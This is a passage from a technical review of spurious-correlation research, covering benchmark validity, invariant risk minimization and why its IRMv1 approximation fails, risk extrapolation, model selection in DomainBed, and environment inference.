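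To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then raised search calls by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy did not generally fall. The judge needed a definition of a necessary tool call, which serves as the core feature here, but no list of cues. Each training run contained only one cue, so it remains unclear what happens when two cues point to the same tool.

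### Whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used published scores for 22 methods to test whether the same methods do well on each benchmark, as they should if the benchmarks all measure resistance to spurious cues. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. The correlation was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a benchmark of common objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and dim light. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

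Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** A network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

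The last criterion requires a measure of similarity, so they introduce a statistic called K. They train one model with ERM and a second copy with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, which makes the spurious cue less useful. They take the probability that each model assigns to the correct labels of the worst test group. K is the logarithm of the ratio of the reweighted model's probability to the ERM model's. A high K means the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty, and a K near zero means reweighting makes little difference.

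K depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the core feature. Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets to check that K behaves as expected. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. It also rose when they added noise to the birds in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and found that it had the same K as Waterbirds.

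The table gives their main values. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher value is better.

| Benchmark | Label and spurious cue | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Finding on a chest X-ray; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
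| Waterbirds | Type of bird; land or water | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Type of bird; urban or rural | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment; identity mentioned | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| ColoredMNIST | Digit; colour | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant; Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
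| ImageNetBG | Nine object types; background | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences; negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three criteria and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. They built Animals vs. Plants as a negative control, in which the region is too hard to recognize to serve as a shortcut, so its failure is evidence that the test works.

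The verdict on ImageNetBG is less clear because the version Bell and colleagues used has no background labels, so the reweighted model could balance only the classes. The K near zero and the even accuracy across "groups" may reflect the missing labels as much as a missing shortcut. The same limitation applies to any unlabelled cue. A benchmark could meet all three criteria for the cue it was built to test while the networks relied on another one. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests need well-defined group attributes.

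K also changes how to interpret the disagreement with NICO++, where it is −0.47. The reweighted model did worse than ERM on the worst group there, so the spurious correlation is not the main difficulty. Deep feature reweighting's low rank on NICO++ is therefore weak evidence that the method fails against spurious cues. It is stronger evidence that averaging scores over both benchmarks mixes two different abilities. The top ranks are also unstable. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%.

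For a new dataset, they recommend calculating its K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their test, methods chosen this way did at least as well as those chosen by two kinds of average over benchmarks on five of eight datasets, including one tie. The gains were mostly small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.3%. On MetaShift, the recommended method did worse, reaching 72.3% compared with 80.0% for the method with the best average over valid benchmarks.

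CelebA has a high K and meets all three criteria, but Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark. They say its binary gender labels, which outside annotators assigned, reinforce views that could harm people who do not fit those labels.

### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use both datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called POTER and compared it with earlier ones. POTER weights each training image by how closely it resembles validation images from the rare groups, then trains once on the weighted data. The table shows some of the paper's worst-group accuracies.

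| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| PDE, which adds training data in stages | Training and validation | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| KNN-RAD, which corrects labels from similar images | Validation | 91.0% | 83.9% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% |

The best Waterbirds scores have barely changed since 2019, when group DRO reached 91.4%. The sampling error is about one point, so the differences among the four remedies are too small to rank them. The amount of labelling required has fallen. POTER matches group DRO without group labels for the training images, although someone still has to identify the cue and label it in the validation set.

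Methods that score equally on the standard version of Waterbirds, which has clean labels and one known cue, can also perform very differently when the training labels are noisy. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% for POTER, 68.9% for KNN-RAD and 52.2% for group DRO.

These comparisons still commonly treat one cue at a time. Jo and colleagues use a single spurious attribute in each of their image datasets and describe work on multiple spurious features as a recent direction. Delzer and Bender state that they consider only one confounder at a time, although several can be active at once. CivilComments, the text benchmark in Jo and colleagues' comparison, covers mentions of eight identities but has only 16 groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. Grouping comments by every combination of the eight mentions and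 two labels would give 512. A classifier that fails only on comments that mention two particular identities together could therefore score well on every group.

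## How invariant risk minimization removes a single cue

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses environment labels instead of group labels. It searches for features whose best prediction rule is the same in every environment, assuming that the best rule for a spurious cue will differ between environments. ColoredMNIST is a natural first test because its training environments differ only in how reliably colour predicts the label.

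### The objective

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. The representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction. In a neural network, $\Phi$ could be everything up to the last layer and $w$ the last layer. Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective as

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

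Here $R^e$ is the risk, or average loss, in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$. ERM also minimizes this sum when the environments are the same size. IRM adds the constraint, which requires that retraining the classifier on any one environment, with the features fixed, could not lower the loss there.

With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier depends only on the average label at each feature value. The constraint therefore requires two environments to have the same average label wherever they share a feature value. Unlike methods that match feature distributions, it allows a feature value to be more common in one environment than in another.

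The constraint alone does not guarantee a useful representation. If the class proportions are the same in every environment, a representation that discards all information about the input satisfies it, because the best constant guess is then the same everywhere. Minimizing the risk rules out this representation if another with lower risk also satisfies the constraint.

### ColoredMNIST reduced to two bits

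*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces each ColoredMNIST image with two numbers so that the objective can be solved by hand. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$, and the colour $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. The original dataset has $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta_e$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test.

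The table shows the average label for several feature values in the two training environments.

| What the representation keeps | Feature value | Average label, colour flip rate 0.1 | Average label, colour flip rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | +1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Shape | +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | Both +1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Both | Shape +1, colour −1 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

Using colour alone violates the constraint because the best prediction for a given colour changes from 0.80 to 0.60 between environments. Using colour and shape together also violates it. Shape alone satisfies it, since its average label is $1 - 2\alpha$ however colour correlates with the label. Kamath and colleagues check every way of grouping the four possible inputs and find only two predictors that satisfy the constraint, one that uses shape alone and one that always outputs zero.

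The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label, so the zero predictor has a loss of 0.5. IRM learns the shape predictor, which outputs 0.5 or −0.5 and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. ERM outputs 0.89 when shape and colour are both +1, and −0.31 when shape is +1 but colour is −1, so the sign of its prediction always follows colour. Its average training loss is about 0.22, well below IRM's. When the colour flip rate rises to 0.9, ERM's loss increases to 0.985, almost twice that of the zero predictor, while IRM's remains 0.375.

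### From the constraint to a penalty

The full objective is hard to optimize because the constraint contains a separate minimization for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation, IRMv1, in four steps.

1. **Replace the constraint with a penalty.** The new objective adds to the risk a measure of how far $w$ is from the best classifier in each environment, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.
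2. **Choose a smooth measure.** The obvious choice is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier. But if the representation shrinks an unstable feature by a factor $c$, the best classifier compensates by multiplying that feature by $1/c$. The distance then grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, although it is zero when the feature is completely gone. Arjovsky and colleagues instead assume a linear classifier and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the best linear fit. This measure falls smoothly as the unstable feature disappears.
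3. **Fix the classifier.** Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so training could shrink the penalty just by rescaling. Fixing $w$ prevents this. For linear predictors, a single number is enough to test the constraint, so $w$ becomes 1 and $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself.
4. **Write the violation as a gradient.** If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier is zero there.

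The result is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, g_e^2 \Big), \qquad g_e = \frac{d}{dw}\, R^e(w\,\Phi)\,\Big|_{w=1}$$

Training does not change $w$, which exists only so that the program can compute the gradient $g_e$. With the squared loss above, the gradient in environment $e$ is the average of $\Phi(X)(\Phi(X) - Y)$. It is zero when scaling all predictions slightly up or down by the same factor would not reduce the loss.

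Suppose a predictor outputs 0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other. The right magnitude is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so these outputs are too small in the first and too large in the second. The gradients are −0.07 and +0.07, and their squares add up to 0.0098. The predictor's two training losses total 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the shape predictor, so the shape predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 24. The penalty weight has to be large because the violation is small even when a predictor uses only the spurious cue.

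IRMv1 weakens the original constraint in two ways. A finite $\lambda$ permits some violation of the constraint, though increasing $\lambda$ can reduce it. The restriction to a single multiplier is more serious, because the original constraint compares $w$ with every possible classifier, while IRMv1 compares it only with rescaled versions of itself. Arjovsky and colleagues recognized this problem and asked whether some predictors that are not invariant might still make both terms of the objective small, but they left the question for later work.

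### The score on ColoredMNIST

On the full images, networks trained with IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points at test over ten runs. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ERM and 73.0% for a network that saw only greyscale images, so IRM recovered most of the accuracy that ERM lost by relying on colour.

Shape alone predicts equally well in all environments, so the gap of four points suggests that the IRM networks still used colour a little, had fitted some noise in the training labels, or both. Arjovsky and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs with the actual frequency of each label. For the most confident predictions, the relation between the two still differed between environments. They suspect there were too few such examples to estimate that relation well.

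The comparison with ERM was also uneven. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRM result came from trying random training settings and keeping those with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The ERM settings were chosen arbitrarily. So 66.9% is the accuracy IRMv1 can reach when the user already has labelled data with the colour relation reversed, which the user could also train on.

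### How the approximation fails with one cue

Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers in the two-bit model to answer the question that the IRM paper had left open. They set the shape flip rate to 0.1 and the colour flip rates to 0.2 and 0.25, so shape is the better predictor in both training environments and the problem should be easier. They solved the model for ERM, for the full IRM objective, and for a variant, here called linear IRM, that uses the single multiplier but enforces its constraint exactly. IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as $\lambda$ grows.

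| Predictor | Loss, colour flip rate 0.2 | Loss, colour flip rate 0.25 | Test loss, colour flip rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the ERM predictor it lists gives 0.30. The order is the same either way.)

Full IRM again uses shape alone. Linear IRM does worse than ERM at test time because it relies more on colour. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the IRMv1 solution moves steadily from the ERM predictor to the linear IRM predictor, so a stronger penalty increases the influence of colour when it should remove it.

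A short derivation, which Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, sent to Kamath and colleagues, explains why. Write the predictor as $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$, and let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$. The gradient in environment $e$ is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, a\, b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for the other leaves $2 w_1 w_2 a = w_2$. One way to satisfy it is $w_2 = 0$, which means ignoring colour. The other is $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, and substituting that into the first equation gives

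$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}}$$

With $a = 0.8$, the weights are 0.625 for shape and 0.331 for colour, compared with 0.692 and 0.246 under ERM. This predictor satisfies the linear constraint exactly and has a lower total training loss than shape alone, so linear IRM selects it.

The predictor passes the test because its errors cancel:

| Inputs | Output | Average label, colour flip rate 0.2 | Average label, colour flip rate 0.25 |
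|---|---|---|---|
| Shape +1, colour +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Shape +1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor is too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling up every prediction would help in the second case and hurt in the first by the same amount, so no common multiplier improves the loss. The predictor still violates the full constraint, because the same output corresponds to different average labels in the two environments.

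Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. The subtraction gives the same result for any two colour flip rates, so a predictor that passes in two environments passes in all of them. Kamath and colleagues show that linear IRM still selects the bad predictor with any number of training environments, as long as each has a colour flip rate below 0.28.

The square root also shows why IRMv1 avoids this failure on the original ColoredMNIST. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2$ is greater than ½, which means a shape flip rate below about 0.146 (or, by symmetry, above 0.854), and the original rate is 0.25. With logistic loss, which is more common for classification, Kamath and colleagues find a similar failure at shape flip rates below 0.077. The 25% label noise that makes ERM fail on ColoredMNIST therefore also protects IRMv1, so success there is weak evidence that IRMv1 will work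 on tasks in which the core feature is very reliable.

However, the failure affects the predictors' confidence but not the classes they predict. All three predictors in the example follow the sign of the shape and are right 90% of the time at test. With squared loss, the predicted class always follows the shape, because the colour weight in the formulas above is always smaller than the shape weight. The problem therefore only matters for applications that use the probabilities.

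The disadvantage that theory predicts for IRMv1 relative to ERM is also weaker in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the same flip rates, using 100 random choices of training settings, and found that IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The disadvantage became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, especially when the researchers made colour the stable feature instead of shape.

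### Equalizing the risks

Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a different test of invariance. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) describes REx as a method for keeping the average risk low while making the risks in the training environments similar. The simpler version, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks as a penalty.

Requiring exactly equal risks would solve the case where linear IRM fails. In the two-bit model, the risk of any fixed predictor is a linear function of the colour flip rate. If the risk is equal at 0.2 and 0.25, it is the same at every rate, including 0.5, where colour carries no information. The best predictor at 0.5 uses shape alone, so it is also the best predictor with equal risks. The requirement rules out the linear IRM predictor because its losses are 0.15 and 0.17.

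But equal risk is the wrong requirement when some environments are harder to predict than others. In the regression example from the IRM paper, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and the noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the correct rule has twice the mean squared error in the second. REx would penalize this rule, while IRM accepts it because the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments.

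Even full IRM can choose the wrong feature because it ignores differences in risk between environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, each of which has a stable relation to the label. Predicting from the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss from the second varies between about 0.455 and 0.5 because its informative values are rarer in some environments. If the second feature's loss is near the low end of that range in all the training environments, IRM chooses that feature, which in the worst case is no better than always predicting zero. So neither test is right for every problem, and choosing between them requires knowing whether the environments differ in difficulty.

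### Small samples and the penalty weight

The calculations so far assume exact probabilities, but a finite sample only approximates them. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with a shape flip rate of 0.25 and colour flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where linear IRM finds the shape predictor. They then changed each rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. The shape predictor no longer satisfied all three constraints exactly, and linear IRM returned the zero predictor. Such errors have little effect on IRMv1 when $\lambda$ is moderate, but above a certain $\lambda$ its solution also drops abruptly to zero.

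The penalty weight therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of using colour but small enough to tolerate sampling error. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no known principled way to choose it. With the original flip rates, the network they selected for having the best IRMv1 objective on the training data had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero. IRMv1 still did better than ERM on that task in most of their randomly chosen settings, so the difficulty was identifying a good network without test data.

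Ahuja and colleagues analyse a version that allows a total squared gradient of up to $\epsilon$. For linear and polynomial models with enough environments, they prove that a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough to bring the solution within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the desired predictor. Halving the guaranteed distance therefore requires sixteen times as many examples. ERM does not approach the desired predictor in these settings even with unlimited data.

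A penalty close to zero is also weak evidence that training has worked. Bae and colleagues report that, with little data per environment, IRMv1 can reduce its penalty almost to zero without finding an invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for non-linear problems, a classifier can come very close to the objective's optimum and still use unstable features on most test inputs. In their example, the environments barely overlap, so the representation can treat the training inputs correctly and behave differently elsewhere.

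### Later repairs

The most direct fix is to remove the restriction to a single multiplier. Bae and colleagues do this with meta-IRM, which borrows a technique for training models that adapt quickly to new tasks. It updates a copy of the network on one environment, measures the updated copy's loss on the others, and adjusts the original network to reduce that loss. An extra term keeps these losses similar, somewhat as V-REx does. Bae and colleagues report better results than IRMv1 on ColoredMNIST and greater stability when data is scarce. Meta-IRM addresses the right weakness, but a few gradient steps do not guarantee an optimal classifier in each environment, so it does not necessarily have the properties of full IRM.

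*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) attributes the two-bit failure to the gap between IRM and its practical versions, and proposes a fix. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) lists variants that penalize differences in risks or gradients, train an ensemble of classifiers, or use Bayesian inference. It concludes that large gaps remain between the ideal objective and the practical methods, even though newer algorithms take the known failures into account.

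Two papers from 2025, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, present IRMv1's penalty with a fixed multiplier as the standard practical form, and the first notes that numerous later methods build on it. By the algebra above, the bad predictor's gradient is exactly zero, so penalizing the gradient's size in another way cannot exclude that predictor. Extending the penalty to simulated environments with other colour flip rates cannot exclude it either, because the gradient is zero there too. Avoiding the bad predictor requires a richer class of classifiers, an additional condition such as equal risks, or training environments in which it has a higher average loss than the shape predictor.

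The most favourable recent evidence for IRMv1 comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained only a linear layer on top of it. They tested three ways of creating a shortcut on three datasets. In one, they inserted "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews so that the word matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 0% at test. ERM's test accuracy was 11.7% and IRMv1's was 67.2%. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data resembling the training set.

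Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a collection of biographies, with the data resampled to control its strength. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

These results still depend on the penalty weight. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on reversed data in 31 of 48 settings, so they too used information a real user would lack. The results of their search also conflict with their main results. For shortcuts created by a hidden common cause, ERM scored higher than IRM at all four penalty weights in all 12 settings, although they write that IRM consistently did better.

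Another experiment shows the drawback of a large weight. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, linking Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones.

| Method | Overall test accuracy | Accuracy lost when the name is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

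The larger weight removed most of the reliance on the shortcut but lowered overall accuracy below ERM's. The 4.9 points may understate the remaining reliance on names, because the effects in the two classes partly cancel.

These experiments don't resolve the two-bit failure, which concerns confidence and appears when the core feature is very reliable. Most of them add label noise of 20% or more, and they report accuracy. The closest comparison is the part of the penalty search that added no noise and inserted words that depended on the label. In that part, IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ beat ERM on two datasets, but on the third, a set of news articles, it reached 73.3% accuracy and ERM reached 80.7%.

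Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, writes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM was limited. One reason he gives is that a label carries only a few bits of information, which leaves many possible explanations open. The other is that the full objective is so hard to optimize that researchers fell back on approximations such as IRMv1. He still defends the underlying principle and sketches a version for language models, in which a model answers the same question from several perspectives and then extracts what the answers have in common. The perspectives take the place of environments, but he notes that they cannot reveal an error that runs through all of the model's training data.

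## How the benchmark decides which feature is spurious

IRM discards colour on ColoredMNIST because the benchmark's designers gave colour two flip rates in the training data and shape only one. If they had varied the reliability of shape instead, the same objective would have kept colour and discarded shape.

### Exchanging shape and colour

The two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues is enough to check this. In this example, colour disagrees with the label at a rate of 0.15 in both training environments, while shape disagrees at a rate of 0.2 in one and 0.3 in the other. The figures below are calculated from the model's definition and do not come from a paper.

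| What the representation keeps | Feature value | Average label, shape flip rate 0.2 | Average label, shape flip rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | +1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Colour | +1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both | Both +1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Both | Shape +1, colour −1 | −0.17 | −0.42 |

Colour is the only feature whose values have the same average label in both environments, so IRM's constraint rules out every predictor that uses shape. IRM learns to output 0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other, with a loss of 0.255 in each environment. Linear IRM learns the same predictor, because its misleading extra solutions appear only when colour's flip rate is below about 0.146, and here it is 0.15.

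A predictor that uses only colour is right 85% of the time if the test environment reverses the correlation between shape and label but leaves the one between colour and label unchanged. In the original ColoredMNIST test environment, where the colour flip rate is 0.9, it is right 10% of the time.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment on images of digits with the same flip rates. IRM scored 66.4% on the original task and 84.7% on the exchanged one, where shape matched the label in only 10% of test images. Networks given only the stable feature scored 72.1% and 85.0%. In both tasks, IRM mostly used the feature whose relationship with the label stayed the same across environments. ERM relied mainly on colour in both and scored 14.5% and 80.1%, because colour was spurious in the original task but stable in the exchanged one.

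### Two causal models, one training set

Without the environment labels, the training data for the two tasks have the same distribution, so ERM could hardly have behaved differently on them. The next table converts the probabilities in Lin and colleagues' example into counts for 8,000 images, 4,000 in each environment.

| Features that match the label | Shape stable, colour flip rate 0.1 | Shape stable, colour flip rate 0.2 | Colour stable, shape flip rate 0.2 | Colour stable, shape flip rate 0.3 | Total in either case |
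|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,700 | 2,400 | 2,720 | 2,380 | 5,100 |
| Shape only | 300 | 600 | 480 | 420 | 900 |
| Colour only | 900 | 800 | 680 | 1,020 | 1,700 |
| Neither | 100 | 200 | 120 | 180 | 300 |

The causal models behind the two datasets run in opposite directions. In the original, the label is a noisy copy of the shape, and the colour is a noisy copy of the label. In the exchanged version, the label is a noisy copy of the colour, and the maker then picks a digit whose shape usually matches the label. Yet both datasets have the same number of images for each combination of matches, including 5,100 in which both features match the label and 900 in which only shape does.

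An algorithm that receives only the pooled images and labels therefore cannot tell whether the test will reverse colour or shape, and no classifier does well in both cases. A shape rule scores 75% when colour is reversed and 10% when shape is reversed, while a colour rule scores 10% when colour is reversed and 85% when shape is reversed. More data would only make the estimates of the same four totals more precise.

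Lin and colleagues prove that for any distribution of inputs and labels that comes from a causal process of this kind, another process yields the same distribution but has different stable features, including some that were spurious in the original. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates the result for several shortcuts. Two causal models can agree on all the training data but disagree on every group of examples in which some shortcuts match the label and others don't.

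The theorem is about pooled data, so it does not apply to IRM, which also receives the environment labels. As the table shows, the same 8,000 images could be given either set of labels, and IRM would keep shape with one set and colour with the other.

### Environments, group labels and test sets

The split into environments in ColoredMNIST is as artificial as the colours, and a different split can leave IRM without useful information. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes an attempt to run IRM on a coloured digit dataset with two colours per label and no environments. The researchers tried four environments, each with one fixed colour per label, and then two environments in which each label's two colours occurred in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM with either split, although a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.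 The second result is unsurprising if each label had its own two colours, as the description suggests, because changing the ratio makes a colour more or less common without changing which label it indicates. The same is true of the backgrounds in Spawrious.

Even when a split determines the stable feature in principle, finding that feature may take too much computation or data. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems with several environments and a single stable direction in the data. Exhaustive search can find this direction from a moderate number of examples, but if a related problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can. They also show that when the label drives the differences between environments, the number of examples needed scales with the inverse square of a measure of those differences.

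Group methods depend even more directly on the designer's choice, because the group labels identify the spurious cue. If the designer groups the same 8,000 images by label and colour and weights the groups equally, colour matches the label 50% of the time and shape still matches it 75% of the time. If the designer groups them by label and shape, with the same weighting, shape matches the label 50% of the time and colour still matches it 85% of the time. The formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise starts from a spurious attribute that each data point already has. It includes no test for deciding which attribute that is.

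The test set then determines which answer scores well. ColoredMNIST's test environment reverses colour and leaves shape alone, so a classifier that uses shape scores higher than one that uses colour. On a test set with the training flip rates, the colour classifier would score higher, and its lead would be larger still on the exchanged test set. Bell and Wang argue that no classifier can generalize to every possible distribution, because any given correlation fails in some distribution. By that standard, every correlation would count as spurious. They find that researchers who appeal to generalization rarely specify which distributions they have in mind. For instance, a correlation that holds in new photographs from another city may fail in photographs from another continent.

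### Validation data

The choice of validation data is easier to overlook. Training requires settings such as the learning rate and IRM's penalty weight, and someone has to choose among the networks that different settings produce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite of seven datasets, and compared three ways to choose:

- **Training environments.** Pick the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
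- **Leave one out.** Train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each. Then retrain on all of them with the settings that did best on average.
- **Test environment.** Pick the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. The comparison allowed 20 settings per method and no early stopping.

The table gives each method's accuracy on ColoredMNIST when the test environment has a colour flip rate of 0.9. Group DRO here uses the environments as its groups, and MMD and CORAL match feature distributions across environments.

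| Method | Training environments | Leave one out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 10.0% | 10.2% | 37.4% |
| CORAL | 10.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MMD | 10.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |

IRM beats ERM by 35 points if the experimenter chooses hyperparameters using data where the correlation between colour and label is reversed, and by essentially nothing otherwise. The flip rates make a colour rule right 85% of the time in the training environments and a shape rule 75%, so choosing by accuracy there rejects any network that learned shape. Holding out one training environment for validation does not help, because colour still matches the label in 80% or 90% of its images. It also leaves IRM with only one environment to train on, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

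If the designer swapped the roles of shape and colour, choosing networks by their accuracy in the training environments would favour the right ones. Whether this selection rule works depends on how the test data relate to the training data, so using it means assuming something about that relationship. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify a selection rule.

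They do not consider selection on the test environment a valid way to benchmark, since it requires data from that environment. But according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), earlier work on most methods of this kind used only this selection scheme. Many of IRM's high scores on ColoredMNIST from that period are therefore open to the same objection as the original 66.9%.

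### Inferring the environments

Many datasets have no environment labels, and several methods try to create them from the pooled data. By Lin and colleagues' theorem, such a method has to bring in an assumption from elsewhere. In environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the assumption is that an ordinary model relies on the spurious cue. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, describe three steps:

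1. Train a reference model $\tilde{\Phi}$ on the pooled data, normally with ERM.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Adjust these probabilities to make IRMv1's penalty as large as possible, which means maximizing the size of the gradient

$$\tilde{g}_e(q) = \frac{d}{dw}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde{\Phi}(x_i),\, y_i\big)\,\Big|_{w=1}$$

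3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred environments.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only colour, the split that most violates the invariance constraint puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. With the 8,000 images above, that gives environments of 6,800 and 1,200. Colour matches the label in 100% of the first and 0% of the second, a much sharper contrast than the original 90% and 80%. Shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of the images in both, so IRM keeps shape.

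On ColoredMNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment labels, and IRM reached 65.5% with the original ones. This gap is about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%.

The pooled images in the exchanged dataset have the same distribution as before, so EIIL behaves the same way. Its reference model relies on colour, the inferred environments are the 6,800 and the 1,200, and IRM keeps shape, which is now the unstable feature. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, EIIL scored 17.8%, while plain ERM scored 80.1%.

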